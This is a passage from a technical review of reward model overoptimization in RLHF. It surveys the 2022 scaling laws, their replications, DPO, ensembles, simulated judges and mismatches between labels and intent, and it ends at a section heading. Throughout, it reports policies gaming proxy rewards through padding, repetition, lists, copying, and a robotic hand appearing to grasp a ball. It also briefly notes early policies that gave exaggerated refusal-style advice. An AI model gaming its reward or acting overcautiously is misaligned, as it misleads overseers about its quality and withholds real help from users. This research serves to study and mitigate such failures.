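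*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that the true reward can change direction at most once as optimization increases. In the example by Kwa and colleagues, it changes direction twice, so the theorem's conditions can't cover every simple proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also saw a rise, a fall and a second rise in calculations with log-normal noise, though they were unsure how reliable the numbers were. The 2022 formulas allow only one peak, so they couldn't describe such a curve.

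A light-tailed error does not protect against overoptimization when the error depends on the goal. In one example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mainly where the goal's value is low, and that value falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

### Missing features

Gao and colleagues compared extremal failure to a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) that had produced very similar curves. In this model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

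Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises until it reaches 20, with all four attributes at 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement are each 7.07 and the total is only 14.1.

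The proxy has no errors in the attributes it includes. The total first rises because the system started with too little revenue and engagement, then falls because the system gives up too much of everything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing any such proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily worse off if two conditions hold. Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The problem disappears if the system can hold the omitted attributes constant.

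Missing features are a plausible explanation for overoptimization of small reward models, which may fail to detect qualities that a larger gold model rewards. They would also explain why β falls as the proxy grows. But the theorem does not relate the number of missing features to the rate of decline, and it is unclear what resource an answer would use up, apart from length.

### Limits on what a policy can do

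In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain the decline geometrically. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a region with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward increases fastest.

Suppose the directions of the proxy and the goal differ by 60 degrees. While the policy can move in the proxy's direction, each unit of movement increases the goal by $\cos 60° = 0.5$. When the policy reaches a side of the region, it has to move along that side. If this turns its path another 45 degrees away from the goal, each unit still increases the proxy by 0.71 but changes the goal by $\cos 105° = -0.26$. Similarly, in the example with three answers, once best-of-n has no B left to replace, it can raise the proxy score only by replacing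 A with C.

Nothing about the proxy changes at the point where the goal starts to fall, and there is no noise. The circle in Garrabrant's example is also a limit on what is possible, so this account is closer to his original idea of extremal failure than an explanation based on unfamiliar data is.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids, with many pairs of goals and proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, the score on the goal rose and then fell. This happened less often when the angle between proxy and goal was small, which fits the finding that larger reward models overoptimize less.

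The geometric account also gives a stopping rule that uses only the proxy. If the angle is at most $\theta$, the rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its unobstructed rate. In the example above, that threshold is 0.87, so training stops as soon as the policy reaches the side. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but stopping early meant forgoing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer would also need to estimate the angle, because language models have far too many possible policies to calculate it exactly.

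### Too little information about the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain to be safe under unlimited optimization. They assume that a highly capable agent optimizing an arbitrary objective would do much worse than an agent acting at random, because it would rearrange the world for an irrelevant purpose. Under this assumption, the proxy has to identify good outcomes and enough alternatives in case the agent can't achieve the first ones.

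Suppose outcomes have values up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and optimizing an arbitrary objective gives about 0.01. Their bound then requires at least 2.3 bits divided by the probability that the agent can achieve a particular outcome. If that probability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit, so the 90,000 comparisons used to train a proxy in the 2022 experiments would supply far too few.

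The numbers are only illustrative. The theorem, like the proof by Aouad and colleagues, unrealistically assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the amount of information required would still be very large. Their model also concerns agents acting in complex environments, which is quite different from answering single prompts.

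They also prove that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a limited degree of optimization that does better than no optimization. They call this Goldilocks' law. Together, the two results imply the familiar rise and fall, but they don't determine where the peak is or how the curve bends.

### Whether the taxonomy predicted the curves

Garrabrant described the goal's rise and fall in 2017, including under best-of-n sampling. But he also described a case with normally distributed scores, in which the goal never falls. The taxonomy gave no way to tell which case reward models would resemble, and neither formula follows from it.

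The regressional account shows that independent, well-behaved noise can reduce the gain but not reverse it. Together with the evidence for light tails, this makes it likely that the reward models' errors depended on the goal. The account also gives α a reasonable interpretation for best-of-n.

"Extremal" is closer to a name for whatever else made the curve fall. Missing features, limits on the policy and lack of information could each cause a decline, and one could call them all extremal. But they call for different remedies, and the label doesn't indicate whether a developer might need a reward model that detects more features, an earlier stopping point or more comparisons.

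Gao and colleagues had the data for a more direct test. Their best-of-n pools contained up to 60,000 answers per prompt, each with a proxy score and a gold score. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score for individual prompts would show whether the relationship bends gradually or breaks at some point. Comparing the size of the errors across gold scores would show whether the errors depend on the goal.

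## Which parts of the 2022 laws have held up

Since 2022, other researchers have repeated the experiment with different models, data and training methods. The rise and fall of the gold score has held up well, and so has the finding that larger reward models and more data help. The formulas have much less support. One group fitted the reinforcement learning formula to new data, but a curve of a different shape fitted about as well. In 2026, one study supplied a rule for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had been unable to find. Another study that year gave reason to doubt that the most accurate reward model is the best one to train against.

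### The rise and fall

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) carried out the closest replication in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using publicly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, about as many as the 2022 gold model. The policy had 1.4 billion, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. They prepared one set of 46,000 comparisons with the gold model's choices and a second version with 25% of those choices reversed at random, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

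Random reversals don't favor any particular kind of answer, but they make the data much less informative. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries 0.19 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a label that is always right, so 46,000 of these noisy comparisons carry about as much information as 8,700 clean ones.

Coste and colleagues' replication is firmer for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n. With PPO, the gold score rose and fell much as it had in 2022. With best-of-n, they found overoptimization hard to see unless the labels were noisy. They stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, because generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of GPU time. Gao and colleagues had continued to n = 60,000.

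The overoptimized answers were often long and repetitive. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained against a single proxy named the right one, then repeated many times that it was a major hub for airlines and a popular destination.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from the penalized objective used in RLHF. For a reward $R$ and a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best possible policy satisfies

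$$R(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The pairwise logistic loss uses only differences between scores, so $c(x)$ cancels. Developers can therefore put the right-hand side into the loss in place of the reward and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty weights. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the data set, instead of using a gold score. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew.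 Runs with weak penalties typically did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

These policies are trained without searching for answers that a reward model scores highly, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and in the data A beat B once and B beat A once. If the starting policy gives A and B equal probability, the loss is smallest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore give the same loss as 1%, 1% and 98%, even though the data contain no comparisons involving C.

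The pattern also appears with more recent models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories, using other Qwen3 models as judges. They rated the results on an Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Between steps 320 and 460 of one run, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by a separate gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501. That 302-point drop means the gold evaluator would prefer the earlier policy's story about 85% of the time.

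Some runs did not reach a clear decline. When Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty weight in DPO, the weakest penalty they tried gave the best gold rating. Weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122, so more optimization was still helping in that range.

### Whether the formulas fit new data

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their GPT-4 win rates with the 2022 reinforcement learning formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance, but about the same error as a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the 2022 best-of-n formula. Their data therefore support using $d$ as the horizontal axis, but don't show whether the logarithmic or the quadratic curve fits better.

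Rafailov and colleagues report how closely each curve fits their points, which does not show whether a curve fitted at small distances from the starting policy would predict the decline at larger ones. This is weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues had for best-of-n, where the formula described data collected after they had chosen it. Rafailov and colleagues also fitted win rates, which cannot exceed 100% and start above zero because the starting policy already wins some comparisons, while the 2022 formulas start at zero and have no built-in ceiling.

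The other studies add little on this point. Coste and colleagues say their curves follow a similar trend to the 2022 curves, but they don't estimate $\alpha$ or $\beta$. Raychev and colleagues fitted curves to their KL measurements but decided not to offer the fits as evidence, because software had smoothed some of the measurements before saving them and some of the saved values were negative, which is impossible for a true KL distance.

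Later researchers have replicated the general shape of the curves but have refitted only one of the formulas. The formulas could still be right, but a developer who used the logarithmic form to predict a policy's behavior far beyond the peak would be relying mostly on the 2022 data.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger reward models have helped in several new settings. Coste and colleagues got better gold scores as they increased the proxy from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues, who studied repeated retraining of the reward model, consistently got better results from proxies with 160 million parameters than from those with 70 million.

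Raychev and colleagues found that using a judge larger than the policy it trains can help. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with judges that gave a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. The five best checkpoints averaged a gold rating of 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with 8 billion and 1,630 with 14 billion. Judges that reasoned first improved less steadily with size, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

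Across all 16 combinations of policy, judge and type of judge, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain in the best quality reached of about 136 points for judges that gave only a verdict and 116 for judges that reasoned. A constant gain per doubling resembles the roughly logarithmic trend of 2022, but that trend was in the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Raychev and colleagues needed six fitted parameters to describe 16 results. The claim that $\beta$ falls smoothly with the logarithm of reward-model size still rests mainly on the original experiment.

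Results on policy size conflict. In the 2022 experiments, the performance of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance. In the DPO experiments, the smallest models moved furthest from their starting policies and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest models trained with IPO showed little or no decline. These results are hard to compare with those from 2022 because the policy in DPO also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy might overoptimize less only because it is also a larger reward model.

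Raychev and colleagues kept the two models separate and saw the opposite pattern with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before judging. Policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, as Gao and colleagues had expected before their results suggested otherwise. But larger policies may also move further in KL distance per step, so the peaks could still occur at similar distances.

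### A rule for the amount of data

More comparisons reduced overoptimization in the 2022 experiments, and later experiments found the same result, but the kinds of answers compared also matter. When Wolf and colleagues retrained their proxies, using all the labels collected so far worked best. They also tried using only the latest round's comparisons, or a sample of the same size from all rounds. These proxies had no more data than the first-round proxy, but policies trained against them still didn't fall to negative gold scores, as the policy trained against the first-round proxy did. The new comparisons helped because they covered the kinds of answers that an optimized policy gives, which a rule based only on the number of comparisons can't capture.

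Aouad and colleagues supplied such a rule for comparisons collected all at once. The highest gold score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They bound the gain by the smaller of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ and $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$, where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a prompt. The first limit comes from the available KL distance, and the second from the available information about which answers suit the prompt.

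The limit from $M$ has a similar proof to the one from $K$. Let $Z$ be how far the best suitable answer among the $2M$ or fewer in the data lies above the average gold score, or zero if none lies above it. A policy that knows nothing about other answers can't gain more than the average of $Z$. For any positive number $t$,

$$t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le \log\big(1+2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}\big) \le \log(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

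The second step replaces the largest of many terms with their sum. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. If the comparisons involve about 1,000 answers that suit the prompt, this bound equals the one from $K$ at 6.9 nats. Optimizing beyond that distance can't raise the bound.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come reasonably close to the limit. With 300,000 comparisons, every pair among 774 answers can be compared, which ranks them all. The policy then picks the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. For a fixed $p$ and very large $M$ and $K$, this achieves at least about 71% of the limit. Noisy labels don't change that figure, because the share of comparisons each answer wins still gives a nearly correct ranking.

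They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired the answers to make 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the smallest data set, with 600 comparisons, covered only two prompts. They then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts.

The proxies therefore had no comparisons for any of the test prompts, and all their gains came from generalization. The theory represents generalization only through $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a simplified measure of how well data carry over between prompts. They do not estimate $p$. At n = 8,192, the largest n they tried, the KL distance is 8.0 nats, so the amount of data is the tighter limit throughout the experiment only if $p$ is below about 0.5%.

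The simpler rule that gains grow with $\log M$ is almost impossible to rule out. For the smallest proxy, it fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones, where it explained 95.4% of the variation against 95.1%. The square-root rule fitted significantly better only for the larger proxies.

The two rules are so close because $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly a straight line in $\log M$ over this range, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. Every tenfold increase in data adds the same amount under the simpler rule, while under the square-root rule, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds 11% less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. Each fit also includes a free constant that the theory doesn't predict, which makes it easier for either curve to match the data.

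The experiment does establish that gains grow very slowly with data, since rules based on $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. The result also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with a method that weighted the same answers exponentially by proxy score, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty. But they did not train any policies, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to reinforcement learning.

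### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, which may make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

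Suppose four of the five proxies score an answer at 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 5, while all five score a second answer at 2.3. The first answer has the higher average, 2.6, but its lowest score is 2, and subtracting half the variance from its average leaves 1.88. The second answer scores 2.3 under both of these more cautious methods, so both choose it.

With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three methods improved the final best-of-n gold score by about 30% with correct labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither cautious method overoptimized, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

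With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold score. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and the gold score fell. Ensembles also added to the gains from larger proxies and more data, which makes them attractive to a developer who can't afford to pretrain a larger model.

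Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained reward models on human comparisons of summaries and of a digital assistant's answers, and on a separate data set for judging whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. To make the ensembles more varied, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each language model.

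The 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about optimized answers. Given the same 16 answers, two models from different pretraining runs chose different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for the assistant. Models from the same pretraining run shared more of their mistakes. Best-of-n summaries chosen with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model had an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five different runs.

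Even the more varied ensembles missed some problems. After reinforcement learning, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims reduces the chance of error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores couldn't reveal the problem.

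The two studies are compatible if ensembles mainly correct errors that differ between reward models. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which wouldn't push all the reward models toward lists or copying. Human comparisons can contain shared biases, and the preferred summaries in these data were slightly longer and copied slightly more. But the human data showed no preference for lists, so biased labels can't explain all of the shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models tend to disagree about borderline cases and may all make the same mistake on answers unlike anything in their training data.

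Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that attach several output layers to one shared model or average the parameters of several reward models into one. Wolf and colleagues combined the proxies from successive rounds of retraining. With 70-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles did no better than the latest proxy alone, but with 160-million-parameter proxies they came close to the results of training on all the data. These methods still offer no obvious protection against errors that every member of an ensemble shares.

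### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

Gao and colleagues suspected, on evidence they considered weak, that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons might determine how robust it is. Later results are evidence against this. Among the five proxies that Coste and colleagues trained on identical data, the one with the highest held-out loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so this result alone would not refute a broad trend. But Rafailov and colleagues also found that, among DPO models of the same size, how accurately a model ranked pairs of answers had almost no relationship to how good its own answers were.

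Raychev and colleagues studied the question with generative reward models, which write out a verdict instead of returning a score. Written rubrics often serve a similar purpose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups rubric grading with learned reward models and language-model judges as evaluators whose blind spots a policy can exploit.

The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Two kinds of smaller judges were then trained on its verdicts. "Answer-Only" judges learned to imitate the verdicts directly. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the gold evaluator's verdict.

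The Thinking judges were more accurate at every size. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train policies with an online version of DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to reduce position bias. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the less accurate Answer-Only judge reached a higher peak rating.

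| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-Only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. All eight reflect only uncertainty from the comparisons used to calculate the ratings. Repeating the training with new random seeds could produce larger differences.

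The same thing happened within a single training run for a Thinking judge. The judge's agreement with the gold evaluator rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but the effect on the policy also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. In DPO, each wrong verdict pushes the policy toward whatever distinguishes the worse story from the better one. If the mistakes are random, these pushes partly cancel. If the mistakes always favor the more ornate story, they add up, and the policy learns to write ornately. A judge that makes fewer but more consistent mistakes could therefore do more damage. Accuracy on existing stories also reveals little about mistakes on the new kinds of stories the policy learns to write. Raychev and colleagues consider this kind of explanation possible but lacked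 the data to test it.

They also can't attribute the difference to reasoning, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods. The gold evaluator may also have favored the Answer-Only judges, since it was an Answer-Only model from the same family. It did overlook some faults. In the setting where both models had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line. An evaluator that sees only two stories for one prompt can't easily notice that repetition. When the researchers asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the Answer-Only policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

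## What a gold reward model leaves out

When a gold reward model defines the goal, its own mistakes don't count as mistakes. If it scores padded answers higher, padding counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer to real human labels, partly because reward models tend to be correlated. They also pointed out that human labels can differ from what people actually want, and called their failure to capture this source of overoptimization the main limitation of their work.

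Three steps therefore separate the score a policy is trained on from what a developer wants:

- The proxy model imitates the gold model imperfectly.
- The gold model imitates human labelers imperfectly.
- The labelers' choices are an imperfect guide to what people want.

The 2022 curves measure only the first step, from the proxy reward model to the gold one. Ordinary RLHF has no gold model, so the first two steps merge into one, from the reward model to the people who labeled its data. The third step, from the labelers' judgments to what people actually want, remains however good the reward model is. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

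### What simulated judges cost and what they miss

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same training methods with human judges and with simulated ones. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they had trained on demonstrations, and collected human choices between its answers to 10,000 instructions.

Comparisons made by humans cost $300 per thousand. Comparisons made by a pool of 13 simulated judges, which combined GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model with various prompts, cost $12 per thousand. To produce training labels, Dubois and colleagues replaced half of the pool's judgments with coin flips, which reversed about a quarter of the labels and halved the price to $6 per thousand.

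The simulated judges were about as good as people on individual comparisons. The pool without coin flips agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, while another person agreed with it 66% of the time. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

With human labels, the policies' win rate against a fixed OpenAI model rose and then fell as optimization increased the reward model's score. This is good evidence that overoptimization isn't just a product of using a model as the gold standard. The result doesn't test the 2022 formulas, because Dubois and colleagues plotted the win rate against the reward model's score instead of the KL distance. The noisy pool of judges reproduced the rise and fall. With labels from a single GPT-4 judge, however, the win rate kept rising and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the results with human labels.

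The GPT-4 judge was too consistent to produce a decline. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one verdict differed from the majority of three others by the same kind of judge. The rate was 35% for people, 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the same pool without the noise and 10% for GPT-4. When they varied the number of judges and the noise separately, the noise accounted for most of the effect. Without it, even the full pool of 13 judges produced no decline. The lowest rate of reversed labels that produced a decline was 25%, and the next rate down that they tried was 17.5%.

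Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still saw the gold score fall. But their proxies had at most 3 billion parameters, and they ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. Dubois and colleagues built their reward models from the 7-billion-parameter policy and stopped at n = 1,024, so a decline might have appeared with GPT-4's labels too at a larger n. Together with the noisy-label results of Coste and colleagues, the comparison suggests Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves are somewhat optimistic. A developer who trains a proxy of the same size on the same number of human labels would probably see an earlier peak.

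Averaging over many judges removes noise but not systematic differences. The majority of four simulated judges disagreed with the majority of four people in 38% of cases, though some of that disagreement is chance because four people are a small panel. Dubois and colleagues also found that simulated judges favored answers from the model they ran on.

Training a policy with PPO on the noisy simulated labels raised its win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% according to the simulated judges. When people judged the best such policy, its win rate was 43%, compared with 44% for the starting policy, so they saw no gain. People gave a policy trained on the consistent GPT-4 labels a win rate of 50%, and one trained on human labels 55%.

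Simulated judges can still be useful for choosing a training method. Dubois and colleagues ranked eleven models by their results with simulated judges and again by their results with people. For the second ranking, they retrained most of their own methods on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.98, so the simulation predicted which methods would work well, but a policy's simulated score was a poor guide to what people would think of that policy.

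### Two preference models from one set of labels

Researchers can also look for overoptimization without a gold model by splitting the human labels in half. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers trained a separate preference model (their term for a reward model) on each half. They optimized policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the first model and used the second only to score the results.

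The two models' scores agreed closely early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores. By then the policy had learned to write answers that the first model overrated. Larger preference models were more robust, which agrees with the 2022 results on proxy size.

The researchers cautioned that the two models might fail in the same ways. A simple example shows how much this could hide. Suppose the first model's score is $G + S + E_1$ and the second's is $G + S + E_2$. Here $G$ is how much people would like the answer, $S$ is an error that both models make, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are errors that only one of them makes. All four are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The variance of $G$ is 1, and that of each error is 0.25. If an answer scores 3 with the first model, the expected value of $G$ is

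$$3 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + 0.25 + 0.25} = 2,$$

while the second model gives it 2.5 on average. The first model overestimates the answer by a full point, and the second reveals only half of that.

Training the two preference models on different comparisons exposes $E_1$ but not $S$, which may come from the labelers, the kinds of answers they compared or the language model that both preference models started from. The gap between the two scores therefore probably understates the true problem.

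### Errors that a whole family of models shares

In the 2022 experiment, the gold model, the proxies and the policies were all GPT-3 models. If GPT-3 models tend to miss a certain kind of factual error, neither the gold model nor the proxies will penalize it, and optimization can make the error more common without lowering the gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run share more of their mistakes than models from different runs. A test would therefore be more independent if the gold model had a different architecture and pretraining data, though this would not remove errors from the human labels.

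Shared errors also limit the benefit of retraining. If each new proxy has the same blind spot, the policy can keep exploiting it. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on common blind spots instead of eliminating them. The survey also notes that when a language model supplies the labels instead of people, the reward model inherits the language model's biases.

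### Checking the scores against people

The most direct check is to show people answers from policies at different stages of training. Anthropic's researchers had crowdworkers talk with two versions of a policy at once and choose the better reply at each turn. They converted the choices into Elo ratings and compared these with the ratings the preference model predicted.

People did prefer the trained policies, but by much less than the preference model predicted. Some of this discrepancy came from a difference between training and testing, not from overoptimization. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while in the test it took part in the whole conversation. The preference model's predictions came considerably closer to the human ratings when it scored the crowdworkers' own conversations. Any comparison between a reward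 model and people therefore has to use the same prompts and conversations for both, or the effect of a change in the test will be mistaken for an error in the reward model.

The preference model was also less accurate when the answers were better. It predicted the human choice 74% of the time for answers from the earliest policies, 70% for answers selected by best-of-n and 67% for answers from policies trained with reinforcement learning. A model can therefore look accurate on its training data but be less reliable on the answers that optimization produces.

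Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to predict the gain in human ratings before any optimization takes place. They use collections of texts, such as summaries and translations, that several people have rated. They then give more weight to texts with high proxy scores and calculate how the average human rating changes. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance, the gain is approximately

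$$A d + B d^2, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r},$$

where $J$ is the human rating, $r$ is the proxy score and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation.

This has the same form as the 2022 best-of-n formula, with $A$ in place of $\alpha$ and $-B$ in place of $\beta$. Choi and colleagues derived theirs by expanding the gain for small amounts of optimization, rather than fitting it to measured curves. $A$ depends on the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings. $B$ depends on whether texts with unusually high or low proxy scores are better or worse than average, with a correction for skewed scores. If ratings and scores are jointly normal, $B$ is zero.

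Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients on 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest. Including $B$ made the predictions more accurate than using $A$ alone. But they tested only KL distances up to 0.10 nats, which is less than best-of-2 produces. They warn that a negative $B$ means the gain is slowing down, not that it will eventually reverse.

The earlier example with three possible answers shows why that warning matters. A rare, poor answer has a slightly higher proxy score than the best answer. The example's coefficients are $A = 0.194$ and $B = -0.008$, which would put the peak at about 139 nats if the formula were applied at any distance. But no policy that chooses among these three answers can be more than 3.9 nats from the starting policy. With the same kind of reweighting, the true peak is at about 0.6 nats. The rare answer barely affects the coefficients, but strong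 optimization makes it common.

The human ratings in Choi and colleagues' work also came from existing collections. When they trained an actual policy with DPO, they used a reward model to score the results. The gain was about half what the idealized calculation gave for the same KL distance. The work therefore connects human ratings to the beginning of the curve, but not to its peak or decline.

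### When labelers reward the wrong thing

A reward model that predicted every label perfectly would still lead to bad results if the labels rewarded the wrong thing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) encountered this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, when they trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They used 60,000 human labels for each task and kept collecting labels on the policy's latest summaries during training to keep the reward model up to date.

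The resulting policies were "smart copiers," in the paper's words. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, skipping greetings and other preliminaries. Labelers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news.

Copying did help with accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each data set and found that 26 and 29 of the policy's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but had not mentioned copying. Copying whole sentences is an easy way to be accurate, so in this respect the policy's behavior fit the instructions.

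But accuracy doesn't easily explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers judged accuracy by checking whether sentences appeared in the source, because this was quick. They acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labelers evaluated.

This mismatch was already in the labels before optimization, as one of their baselines shows. The baseline copied the first three sentences of the source, and labelers preferred the result to human summaries 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news. They even slightly preferred it to the trained policy's summaries. Training produced a policy that exploited this preference for copying.

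More labels from the same people would not have revealed the problem. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the labelers whose choices it was trained on, because success shows only that the policy has learned what those labelers choose. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the labelers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Comparing these agreement rates is an easy way to look for a gap between labels and intent, although it assumes that the researchers know what they want.

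The question labelers are asked can also cause the gap. When Anthropic collected data on harmful requests, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two replies. The preference model learned from these choices what to avoid, but little about what makes a reply good. Some early policies responded to any sensitive topic with the same exaggerated advice, such as suggesting therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

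Even careful labelers are not the people who will eventually use the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that RLHF relies on judgments made in a controlled setting matching what users will want later.

### Answers that convince without being right

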